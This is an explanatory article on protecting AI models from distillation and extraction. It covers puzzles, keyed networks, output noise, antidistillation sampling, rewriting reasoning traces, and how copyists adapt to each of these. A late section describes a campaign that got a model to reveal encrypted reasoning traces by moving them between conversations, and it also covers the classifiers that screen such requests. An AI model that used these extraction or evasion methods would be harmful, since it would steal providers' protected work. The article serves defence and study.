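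| Customer | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | – |
| Copyist with suitable photographs | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 92% |
| Copyist with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 88% |
| Copyist with artificial images | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 87% |

Honest customers waited 3 to 23% longer in the three main tests, and the answers they received did not change. Dziedzic and colleagues aimed to keep this increase below a factor of two. They describe the increase for attackers as up to 100 times, though individual results ranged from almost no increase to 289 times. The attacker who had suitable photographs made the best copy and waited no longer than an honest customer.

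The large multiples also apply to a very low starting cost. If a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour, the 86,185 seconds in the table cost about $1.20. Even the 20 million artificial queries would cost about $37 more than before. Harder puzzles would cost attackers more, but they would also slow down honest customers with unusual queries or old computers.

The defence is also weak against fake accounts. An account with a difference of 1,000 units gets a puzzle about 1,760 times as long as an account with no difference. If the copyist spreads the same queries over ten accounts, each has a difference of about 100 units and gets a puzzle only twice as long as an account with no difference. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest charging for each query separately to prevent this, but leave testing the idea to future work.

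Applying the method to a chat assistant would also be difficult. The provider would have to train dozens of language models as teachers and find a way for them to vote on a long reply. Someone distilling the assistant with real users' prompts would probably be in a similar position to the copyist with suitable photographs.

### Models that need a key

Account checks stop working once a thief has the weights. *AUTHNET*, by Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), tries to make stolen weights useless by training an image classifier to work only on inputs that carry a secret pattern. The pattern consists of a mask, which multiplies each pixel by its own factor, and a constant offset:

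new image = mask × image + offset.

The owner trains an ordinary classifier and picks a middle layer. Some units in this layer are almost always inactive, and the owner searches for a mask and offset that activate them. The owner then retrains the later layers to give correct labels when these units are active and wrong labels when they aren't. About 5% of the layer's units are enough, and the model's architecture doesn't change, so the lock adds little computation per query.

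Cai and colleagues tested six types of network. Accuracy with the key was on average 1.18% lower than that of an unprotected model, and without the key it averaged 22.03%. They also report that the lock withstood pruning (removing some of the weights) and fine-tuning (training the stolen model further on other data).

Such resistance must have a limit, because a thief with enough labelled photographs can always train a new classifier. AuthNet's early layers make this easier, because the owner retrains only the later layers and the early ones can still extract useful features from ordinary images. The thief could keep those layers and train new final ones, as the legitimate owner does in eNNclave.

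The key must also stay secret, and someone who sees images both before and after the key is applied can calculate it. Suppose a pixel changes from 0.2 to 0.23 in one image and from 0.8 to 0.77 in another. Its mask value is then

(0.77 − 0.23) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9,

and the offset is 0.23 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.05. Apart from rounding errors, two images reveal the whole key.

Cai and colleagues suggest adding the pattern in a sealed container or separately from the model. However, if the modified images go from the container to an unprotected machine, a dishonest host can send two photographs of its own and compare the results. Running the whole model in the container would prevent this, but it would also protect the weights without AuthNet. The built-in key is therefore most useful if a thief steals only a file of weights, for example from a backup, and never sees the system in use.

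### Separate keys for separate customers

A company that licenses a model to several customers may also want to know which of them passed it on. Training a slightly different version for each customer would be far too expensive for a large model. *EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) needs only one training run. It encrypts the labels in the training data, so the model learns to output ciphertexts, and each customer gets a different secret key to decrypt them.

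A ciphertext has three parts, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and a secret key is a pair of numbers (a, b). The customer calculates

label = u₃ / (u₁^a · u₂^b).

In a toy version that does all arithmetic modulo 23, two customers have the keys (4, 2) and (7, 1). For the ciphertext (4, 18, 18), both keys give a denominator of 6. Both customers get label 3, because 3 × 6 = 18. The owner can also find out which key someone is using by creating a malformed ciphertext, such as (2, 18, 13). The first key then gives label 4 and the second gives label 9.

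Someone with the wrong key gets a meaningless label. According to Mu and colleagues, customers with the right key get answers about as accurate as those of an unprotected model. They prove that the encryption is secure under a standard assumption, but the proof covers only the ciphertexts, not the network that produces them. To choose the right ciphertext for a photograph of a cat, the network must already distinguish cats from dogs. A thief with some labelled photographs could probably ignore the ciphertexts and train a new last layer, without breaking the encryption.

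A customer with a valid key can copy either kind of model even more easily. They submit ordinary photographs, use the key to get correct labels, and train their own network on the labelled photographs. The training data doesn't include the secret pattern or the ciphertexts, so the new network works without a key. Cai and colleagues report that AuthNet resists extraction, but they assume the attacker doesn't know the key.

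*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control over who uses them, states this limit as a theorem. No such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. To prevent copying, the owner must limit the number of answers N to

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error of the copy, δ is a small probability of failure and c is a constant. Preventing copies with an error of 10% requires a limit 100 times lower than preventing copies with an error of 1%.

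## Altering the answers: statistical obfuscation

A provider that can't stop a copyist from collecting answers can still make each answer less useful for training a copy. The simplest way is to return less detail. A classifier that computes probabilities of 70.3% for cat, 20.1% for dog and 9.6% for fox can return only the label "cat", round the probabilities to 70%, 20% and 10%, or list only the top two. The provider can also add random noise to the probabilities.

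Statistical obfuscation alters the model's output after it has been computed, so it takes almost no extra computation. A language model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token. Adding a random number to each of 100,000 scores takes a few hundred thousand more operations, or about 0.002%.

The protection can be just as slight. In the earlier logistic regression example, three exact probabilities gave the copyist the weights 2 and −1 and the bias −0.5. If the provider rounds the probabilities to two decimal places, the same calculation gives 2.01, −1.03 and −0.49. Rounding to one decimal place still gives 1.79, −0.98 and −0.41, and extra queries would reduce these errors. Returning only the label is a much stronger defence, but some honest customers need the probabilities. For example, a hospital that sends doubtful scans to a doctor has to distinguish a 55% diagnosis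 from a 99% one.

Random noise has a different weakness, because a copyist can average it away. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging the answers to 100 identical queries reduces it to 0.01. The provider can prevent this by calculating the noise from the query and a secret key, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. But the copyist can then average the answers to slightly different queries.

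### Stating the trade-off

Since any defence of this kind also affects honest customers, the provider wants the most protection for a given amount of damage. In *Model Privacy*, Wang and colleagues write this as

maximise PLₙ(M), subject to uₙ(M) = U,

where M is the defence, uₙ(M) is the utility loss defined at the beginning, and U is the loss the provider will accept. PLₙ(M), the privacy level, is the error of the best copy that n queries allow:

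PLₙ(M) = inf over (Q, T) of sup over f\* of E[ℓ(f\*, f̂ₙ)].

Q is the copyist's way of choosing queries, and T is the method of learning from the answers. The copyist picks Q and T to minimise the error on whichever model f\* is hardest to copy. The provider then picks the defence that maximises this error.

An earlier proposal, information laundering, randomises both the query and the answer. The provider replaces the customer's query X with another query X′, runs the model on X′ to get Y′, and replaces Y′ with the published answer Y. In *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, Wang and colleagues choose the two random replacements to minimise

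E[D(honest answers, published answers)] + β₁ · I(X; X′) + β₂ · I(Y′; Y).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the first term represents the damage to customers. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the defence. If both are zero, the provider changes nothing, and if either is infinite, the answer does not depend on the query. In the best solution, the provider is more likely to swap one query for another if the model would answer both similarly.

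Suppose a model labels photographs as cats or dogs, both equally common, and the provider leaves the queries alone but flips each label with probability q. The average divergence is −log₂(1 − q), and the published label reveals 1 − H(q) bits about the true one, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

With β₂ at about 0.5, the sum is smallest when q is 10%. Each answer then carries 0.53 bits instead of 1, and honest customers get one wrong label in ten.

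This is a poor trade-off if the flips are independent, because a copyist can send the same query five times and take the majority answer, which reduces the share of wrong labels from 10% to 0.9%. The formula measures what a single answer reveals, but a copyist collects thousands of answers. The method is also hard to apply to a large model, because the provider needs a probability for replacing each possible query with every other one.

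### Why independent noise protects so little

*Model Privacy* takes the number of queries into account. One of its theorems concerns a copyist who uses the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the answer to a new input by averaging the answers to the k most similar queries. The model has d inputs between 0 and 1, and its output changes only gradually with them. The copyist and the honest customers draw their queries at random from the same distribution, and both judge answers by squared error.

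The table shows how the copy's error depends on the number of queries n and the utility loss U. The figures are for d = 2 and U = 0.01, and leave out constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify.

| Defence | Squared error of the copy | 10,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at most n^(−2/d) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Independent noise | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
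| Constant shift | U | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With two inputs, the k nearest of n queries lie within a distance of roughly √(k/n). Averaging their answers adds a squared error of about k/n but reduces the noise from U to U/k. The total, k/n + U/k, is smallest when k = √(nU). In the example, k is then 10 and each term is 0.001. With more queries, the copyist can average over more neighbours that are also closer, so the protection weakens.

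Averaging does not remove a constant shift. If the provider adds 0.1 to every answer, the utility loss is 0.1² = 0.01, and the average of ten neighbouring answers is still 0.1 too high. Wang and colleagues prove that no defence with the same utility loss can make this copyist's error grow at a faster rate than U.

Noise that is similar from one answer to the next is a compromise. If the correlation between two answers' noise falls slowly with the number of queries between them, in proportion to that number to the power −γ, the copy's error in this example becomes

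(U/n)^(2/(d+2)) + U · n^(−γ).

With γ = 0.1, that is about 0.005 after 10,000 queries and 0.0026 after a million. This result holds for every learning method, but it assumes that the copyist's queries are random.

The constant shift would give less protection in practice than in the theorem. A copyist who has only the provider's answers can't detect the shift, because the model plus 0.1 is also a possible model. But a copyist who also has some true data can measure it. Suppose they have 25 observations, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The average difference between these and the copy's predictions gives the shift with a standard error of 0.1/√25 = 0.02. After the copyist subtracts this estimate, the remaining squared error is about 0.0005, with 0.0004 from the estimate and 0.0001 from the copy itself. That is a twentieth of the error in the theorem and half of what independent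 noise would cause.

Honest customers could make the same correction if they had true data, but many buy predictions because they lack it. The shift can also hurt them more than independent noise with the same utility loss. If a shop added up 1,000 sales forecasts, the total would be wrong by 100 with the shift, but by about 3 with independent noise. The shift does not harm a customer who only ranks options, or hinder a copyist who wants the model for ranking.

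### Leading the copyist to the wrong model

Wang and colleagues get more protection by targeting the copyist's learning method. Their "order disguise" defends against someone who fits a polynomial and uses a standard statistical criterion to decide how many powers of x to include. The provider chooses a power k higher than any in its own model and adds two patterns to the answers, scaling their sum to the permitted utility loss. One pattern is proportional to xᵏ. The other is the part of xᵏ that lower powers can't reproduce, which does more to convince the copyist that the model contains xᵏ.

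The copyist fits a polynomial of the wrong degree. The alteration is small for most queries but grows steeply as inputs become rarer and more extreme, so the copy's error on new inputs can be much larger than the error in the answers to the queries. Under some conditions, the ratio of the copy's error to the utility loss grows without limit as the number of queries increases.

The main experiment used the model (2x − 1)² and between 20 and 500 queries. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy. Independent noise helped only slightly, and correlated noise helped somewhat more. Order disguise was the only defence that made the copy's error larger than the utility loss. The comparison across query numbers used a utility loss of 0.25, which is about the average square of the true answers. Few customers would pay for predictions with errors as large as the true values, but the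 team also tested smaller losses, down to 0.01.

The provider also needs to see all the queries before answering any, because the second pattern depends on the whole set. It has to guess the copyist's method correctly too. A copyist who knows the model is quadratic can choose to fit only quadratics, which removes all of the second pattern and part of the first.

A test on hate speech detection is closer to a commercial service. The provider's model was trained on 159,566 comments labelled as normal or toxic. The attacker sent it 1,000 to 5,000 sentences and trained a smaller network on the returned probabilities. With no defence, 1,000 answers were enough to train a copy with 85% accuracy. At an assumed one cent per sentence, those answers would cost $10, compared with more than $1,000 to label the original training data.

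Three existing or simple defences hardly helped. The new defence, "misleading shift", finds the most common label among the queries and multiplies its odds by a constant. If most comments are normal and the constant is 2.72, a comment the model rates 60% likely to be toxic is reported as 36%, and one rated 95% is reported as 87%. The copy learned to label almost every comment normal. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it caught with the share of its toxic labels that were correct, was close to zero.

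This is again a constant shift, applied to the logarithm of the odds, so the comments stay in the same order, from least to most toxic. With a hundred labelled comments, a copyist could probably notice that the copy flags too few comments and lower its threshold from 50% to about 27%. Honest customers who kept the 50% threshold would miss every toxic comment that the original model scores between 50% and 73%.

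### Poisoning the probabilities

Other defences keep the top label correct and alter only the probabilities. Lee and colleagues change them as much as possible without changing the top label. According to Wang and colleagues' *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, Orekondy and colleagues (2020) limit how far the published probabilities can be from the true ones, and within that limit choose values that send the copy's training in a wrong direction.

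In the earlier distillation example, the original model gave a photograph probabilities of 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for fox, while the copy gave 50%, 30% and 20%. Training changes the copy's scores in proportion to the difference, (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), so the cat score rises. Suppose the provider instead publishes 45%, 40% and 15%. The label is still "cat", but the difference is now (−0.05, 0.1, −0.05), so training lowers the cat score and raises the dog score. This change is at an angle of 120 degrees to the first, so it moves the copy away from the original.

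The provider doesn't know the copy's current probabilities and has to estimate them with a model of its own. The copyist can also ignore the probabilities and train on the label. A defence that never changes the top label therefore can't protect better than returning only labels, at least against a copyist who suspects it. It may be worse for customers than returning only labels, because misleading probabilities are more dangerous than missing ones.

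Someone copying the model might also learn to reverse the alteration. If the method is public, they can apply it to a model of their own, whose true probabilities they know, and train a second network to recover the original answers from the altered ones. This attack fails only to the extent that the alteration destroys information, which honest customers then lose too.

### Text that is bad to learn from

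A language model's customers see words instead of probabilities, so the provider has to alter the text. Most research on doing this concerns reasoning traces, because they are valuable training material. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced, changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider uses a small stand-in for the student, called the proxy, and works as follows:

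1. It calculates once which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on a chosen task, such as mathematics. It saves a second proxy with that change.
2. For each new token, it runs both proxies and compares the probabilities they give to every possible token. A student that learns to imitate tokens the damaged proxy prefers will tend to get worse at the task.
3. It raises the chances of those tokens, in proportion to

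p_teacher(token)^(1/τ) · e^(λ · Δ(token)).

Here Δ is the difference between the two proxies' log-probabilities, divided by the size of the change in the weights. τ is the usual setting for how random the text is, and λ is the strength of the defence.

Suppose τ is 1, λ is 0.5, and the teacher assigns two words probabilities of 60% and 40%. If Δ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second, their probabilities become 36% and 64%. A nonsensical word with a probability of one in a million and a Δ of 4 would still appear about seven times in a million. A higher λ would make such words appear more often.

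The main overhead is running two proxies. In the experiments, the teacher had 7 billion weights and each proxy about 3 billion, so the defence added roughly 86% to the arithmetic per token. For a teacher that uses 300 billion weights per token, the same proxies would add about 2%.

The defence made the student worse than it had been before distillation, while the teacher still scored 70%. Making the teacher's text random enough to have the same effect on the student reduced the teacher's score to 20%. But 70% is also a heavy loss. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same teacher scores 89% without a defence on GSM8K, one of the two mathematics tests in the study.

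Test scores also don't measure some of the damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the model switches to another language partway through answering an English question. The final answer can still be right, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't fall, but a customer who wants to check the reasoning can't follow it.

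### Rewriting the reasoning

Another approach lets the teacher write normally and changes the text afterwards. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) removes the teacher's remarks to itself and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it, but leaves the teacher's answers unchanged. It reports an effect on students with up to 32 billion weights, though Ma and colleagues consider the effect limited.

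Another defence has a second language model rewrite each trace, with instructions to keep the answer correct but make the text bad for training. A further model proposes candidate instructions, and the researchers train small student models on the rewritten traces to find which instruction lowers accuracy most. The best instruction left students with less than 20% accuracy on two mathematics tests and cut their accuracy by up to 61%. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones.

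Rewriting raised the teacher's scores by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other because a larger model was correcting a smaller one's mistakes. The rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion weights, and the teacher had 7 billion. A provider protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. It would also have to generate every answer twice, and customers would wait for the complete first version before they saw any of the second.

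Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid the second model. They collect 200 pairs of ordinary and restyled answers for each of four styles: informal notes, irrelevant digressions, false starts and heavy jargon. The average difference between the teacher's internal values for the two versions gives a direction v for each style. While the teacher writes, the provider changes its internal values x at chosen layers to

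x + α · ‖x‖ · v,

where v has length 1, ‖x‖ is the length of x and α sets the strength. This is a single vector addition per layer, so it takes almost no time. The provider does it only for users it suspects of copying, and picks a style at random for each request so that the copyist can't look for one fixed pattern.

The effect is also smaller. On GSM8K, three students lost about 9 to 11% of their accuracy, and a stronger one lost 6 to 7%. The digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32%. The defence stopped working if it missed too many requests. Students trained with only half the answers altered did about as well as students trained on normal ones, so a copyist who keeps half of their traffic unsuspected loses almost no accuracy. The damage became pronounced only when at least three quarters of the answers were altered.

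### Copyists who adapt

A copyist might first try paraphrasing the answers. Ma and colleagues tested a small paraphrasing program, and it made the student models even worse because it broke up the structure of the reasoning. Ngo and Chattopadhyay used a somewhat better paraphraser, but its output was still poor training material.

They then instructed a general language model with 14 billion weights to rewrite the answers like a careful tutor, keeping every fact and calculation and removing irrelevant sentences. The model had no information about the four styles, yet its versions were easy to learn from. Answers with digressions, false starts or jargon even became better training material than before, because they were long and detailed. Any company that could benefit from copying a frontier model has a model of this size. Ma and colleagues' defence has not been tested in this way, so its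 resistance to paraphrasing is weak evidence that it works.

Copyists can also train the student further with reinforcement learning after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies stopped too soon, because a real copyist would take this extra step. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and trained a student with half a billion weights on each set of answers.

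The altered answers clearly harmed the students immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, the students from the two weaker settings were almost as good as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and at that setting the teacher was also useless to customers.

Reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on. If a student solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 16 attempts will include at least one success 81% of the time, and training can strengthen whatever worked. Distillation is useful because it increases the number of problems the student solves at least sometimes. Altered answers can make a student less reliable without removing that benefit.

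The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the effect could be weaker for large models or for tasks where success is hard to check. Javaheri and colleagues also have a more general doubt, because a mathematician and someone copying the model may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would make it less useful to both. They conclude that altering single answers probably can't prevent distillation, except in narrow areas such as hacking, where a provider can reasonably refuse to answer. They think examining many related queries together is more promising.

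### Worse answers for suspects

If every alteration that hurts copyists also hurts customers, the provider can try to alter answers only for copyists. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended this in their September 2026 advisory, asking American AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies suggest shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and changes of style. CyberInsider adds that providers could send suspicious requests to a weaker model.

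The agencies don't want the provider to tell the suspect about the change, as Hsiao (2026) also reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*. They reason that a copyist who knew would look for another route. They do want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. Ngo and Chattopadhyay make the same argument for secrecy. A copyist whose account is closed can open another within minutes, but one who unknowingly collects bad answers wastes money on them and finds out only after training.

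The alteration may not stay secret for long. According to the advisory, the accused companies have systems for detecting such countermeasures. A copyist can send mathematics problems with known solutions through several accounts and compare the scores. If the alteration reduces accuracy from 90% to 80%, about 100 problems per account are enough to see the difference. An alteration that keeps every answer correct would escape this check, but a rewriting model can undo that kind.

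The provider can't easily tell whether altering its answers works. It can count the answers it refuses to give, and Anthropic reports its progress as a fall in the amount of data that distillers collect. But to know how much damage altered answers had done, the provider would need to know how good a rival's model would have been if trained on unaltered ones.

### The wrongly suspected customer

In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% affected 10,000 of a provider's 10 million honest customers. If the detector also finds 90% of 24,000 copying accounts, the number Anthropic disclosed in February, it flags 21,600 of them. Almost a third of the accounts that get worse answers would then belong to honest customers. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the provider would wrongly flag 1,000 customers, or about 4% of all flagged accounts.

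The advisory's executive summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while the detailed advice, as CyberInsider describes it, covers cases where the provider is highly confident. The difference could affect thousands of customers. Companies with heavy automated traffic and researchers who run standard tests are the most likely victims, because their queries look most like a copyist's.

If a provider mistakenly flags a company and silently gives it shallower answers, the company may blame its own software, ship a program with a bug that the full model would have caught, or pay for a lower grade of service for months. It would know at once if its account were closed and could complain, but it can't appeal a decision it doesn't know about. The provider also loses the complaints that would have revealed its detector's mistakes, so it may underestimate its false-positive rate. Ngo and Chattopadhyay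 leave the harm to wrongly flagged users for future work.

The formal measure of utility loss hides this problem because it is an average. If 0.1% of honest customers get answers that are worse by some amount u, the average loss is only 0.001u. Targeted alteration therefore appears to cause almost no loss in the inequality given at the start, although a few customers bear all of it without having agreed to.

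Altered answers can harm people who aren't the provider's customers. Altered replies to Moonshot's relay would have reached Moonshot's own users, who didn't know that Claude was involved. They can also reach honest people who buy access through a reseller whose accounts a copyist also uses.

A provider can reasonably defend withholding detail or using a weaker model if its terms say that it may do so for accounts it suspects. A general notice doesn't tell any particular copyist that they have been caught. The provider could also let businesses verify their identity in exchange for a promise of unaltered answers, have a person review each flag that lasts more than a few days, and refund customers it flagged by mistake. SecureWorld points out that, now that the advice is public, legitimate heavy users may reasonably wonder whether their answers are being downgraded, and verification would give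 them a way to find out.

Deliberately false answers are much harder to justify. The provider can't know who will rely on them, and a wrong dose or faulty code does the same harm whether or not the person who asked was a copyist. False answers would also be a poor defence, because they are the easiest alteration for a copyist to detect. A provider certain enough to give someone wrong answers could close the account instead.

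## Hidden reasoning: three defences used together

A provider can hide a language model's reasoning trace without changing its final answer. The trace is the text the model writes to work through a problem. Asked for 17 × 23, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 3 is 51, and that the sum is 391. The customer might see only the answer, 391, and a summary such as "I split the multiplication into two parts".

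Anthropic and OpenAI protect these traces with all three families of defence. The summary is a form of obfuscation because it withholds detail. Encryption lets the customer store the full trace without being able to read it. Authentication checks which account a trace came from, and the companies also monitor requests for attempts to extract traces.

### What full traces add to a copy

A student model trained on a summary has fewer worked steps to imitate than one trained on the full trace. For example, a student trained on full traces might solve 80% of a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries might solve 72%.

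How well summaries protect against copying depends on the student's score before training. A student that could already solve 60% of the problems gained 60% as much from summaries as it would have from full traces, while one that could solve 70% gained only 20% as much.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, includes an experiment that compares training on summaries with training on full traces. The results are in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI recorded one of its strongest models doing programming and defensive security work. It then trained two copies of the same student model on the records, one with summaries and the other with full traces, and gave both a little reinforcement learning. Both copies took two security tests. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit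 known flaws in software such as browser components.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for students that could use about 520,000 tokens of reasoning. With only about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning reversed, and the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% while the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI still concluded that hiding the traces limits how much skill a copyist can transfer.

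The table also suggests that someone copying the model without the full traces can make up much of the loss caused by the defence by adding reinforcement learning, which takes more computation. On both tests, the student trained with summaries and reinforcement learning did better than the one trained with full traces alone.

Javaheri and colleagues trained a model on data that any customer can easily get from current interfaces, then applied reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning improved as much as it would have from attacks that extract the full traces. They conclude that a defence probably doesn't work if it reveals enough for a copyist to reconstruct the trace approximately. Their finding and OpenAI's may both be right, because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and a longer run might have closed the gap.

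Someone copying a model can also ask it to write a substitute for its hidden reasoning. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind finished answers and write it out step by step. Encrypting the original reasoning doesn't prevent this, because the substitute is part of an ordinary reply.

### Encrypting a trace that the customer stores

Deleting the trace after each answer would keep it from the customer, but the model often needs it again. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by using software tools, may stop to run a search and then continue from the result. Without its earlier reasoning, it would have to work out its plan again. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving the model its earlier reasoning because this improves the answers and lowers the cost.

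The provider could store the trace itself, but some customers can't or won't let it keep their conversations. Their software resends the whole conversation with every request. To include the trace, the provider encrypts it with a key that only the provider holds and sends the ciphertext to the customer with the answer. The customer's software returns the ciphertext with the next message, and the provider decrypts it and adds the trace to the model's input.

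Anthropic adopted this arrangement with its Claude 4 models. According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), these models return a summary of their reasoning and an encrypted copy of the whole, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning. Anthropic tells developers to pass the encrypted copy back unchanged.

The encryption costs almost nothing. A trace of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text. A modern processor core can encrypt at least a gigabyte a second, so encrypting the trace takes about 40 microseconds, and decrypting it takes the same. At the 5 cents an hour assumed earlier for a core, the two steps together cost about a billionth of a dollar. Generating the trace costs the customer 25 cents at $25 per million tokens. Homomorphic encryption is expensive because a machine has to compute on the ciphertext. Here, the customer's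 software only stores the ciphertext, and the model reads the decrypted text.

That last step is also the weak point. Once the provider decrypts the trace, the trace becomes part of the model's input, and a language model can repeat its input. However good the encryption is, the trace stays secret only if the model doesn't repeat it.

### The July 2026 campaign

In July 2026, people using thousands of accounts exploited this weakness in OpenAI's service. They copied encrypted traces from one conversation into another, where the service decrypted them, and got the model to write them out as readable text. OpenAI disclosed the campaign on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption" or get into stored conversations.

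CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

Some of the 16,000 requests may have failed. Even if all had succeeded and each had yielded 10,000 tokens, the operators would have collected 160 million tokens in those two days, less than 1% of the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Olmo 3. But the growing number of users suggests that the campaign was still expanding when OpenAI stopped it. The requests averaged four per user, so a limit on each account would have been as useless here as in the campaigns against Claude.

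OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but said it was unclear whether all of it was connected. Ruberry (2026), in the Semafor news report *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, describes this more broadly as an allegation against Moonshot itself.

There is little public evidence for either version. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution, and OpenAI told CyberScoop that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". Two earlier accusations make the attribution more plausible. Anthropic said in February that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and the NSA, CISA and FBI named Moonshot in an advisory that lists extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics. But neither accusation is evidence of who ran the accounts in July,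 and Anthropic competes with Moonshot.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports the same weakness at Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. It also shows that encrypted traces that developers had published with their session logs contained passwords and personal data.

### Tying a trace to its conversation, account and model

The repair is to make an encrypted trace useless anywhere except where it came from. A provider can do this with a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that nobody can calculate without a secret key k:

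tag = MAC(k; trace, earlier messages, account, model).

The provider sends the tag with the encrypted trace. When the trace comes back, the provider recalculates the tag from the conversation and account it now sees. If the customer has changed even one word of an earlier message, the two tags differ and the provider doesn't show the trace to the model. The calculation takes microseconds, so this repair needs about as little computation as the encryption.

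OpenAI introduced a check of this kind with GPT-6.2 in November. If someone edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also stopped older models with weaker protection from reading the traces of newer ones. Otherwise, an attacker could pass a trace from the newest model to whichever model was easiest to trick into revealing it.

Anthropic has similar rules. According to its *Preserved thinking* help page, the service checks that a trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the customer's software gets an error, or it can continue without the trace. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created since August 31, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all accounts.

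On four of its models, including those two, Anthropic also restricts the use of each trace to the account that created it and any linked accounts. A copyist therefore can't move a collection of encrypted traces to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. The restriction also protects customers who publish a conversation by mistake, because a stranger can no longer use another account to get at the reasoning inside it.

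Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer documentation specifies which models can read each other's traces. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, can read traces from its own and earlier generations but not from the newer Fable models. If a customer switches to a model that can't read a trace, the service omits the trace without returning an error and makes it available again when the customer switches back.

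### Screening requests and replies

A copyist can still try to get the model to reveal its reasoning within the conversation where the trace belongs. No tag can prevent this, because the trace matches the conversation. 日本時事新聞 describes three further layers in OpenAI's system. OpenAI uses attacks that worked in the past to train the model to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning, while also training it to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks the customer's messages, and another checks the model's replies.

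OpenAI's second classifier checks both the model's reply and any text the model sends to a tool when working as an agent, such as a query to a search engine. The customer's software can see that text, so a model that kept its reasoning out of the reply could still copy it there.

Anthropic uses classifiers in two stages. In a typical system of this kind, a small, fast classifier reads all the traffic and a larger one checks only what the first has flagged. If the first wrongly flags 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 4% of those, the share of honest requests that they block is

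0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008,

or 0.08%. The larger classifier has to read only a little over 2% of the traffic, so the second stage adds little to the cost of an average query.

OpenAI also looks for links between accounts and closes whole groups at once, totalling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Its revised usage policies, in force since November 20, explicitly ban attempts to extract protected reasoning. They also require anyone who resells direct access to its models to get approval first, but not companies that only build the models into their own products. The approval rule could help prevent resellers from hiding their customers, although it can't bind grey-market sellers who already ignore the terms.

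### Two results that measure different things

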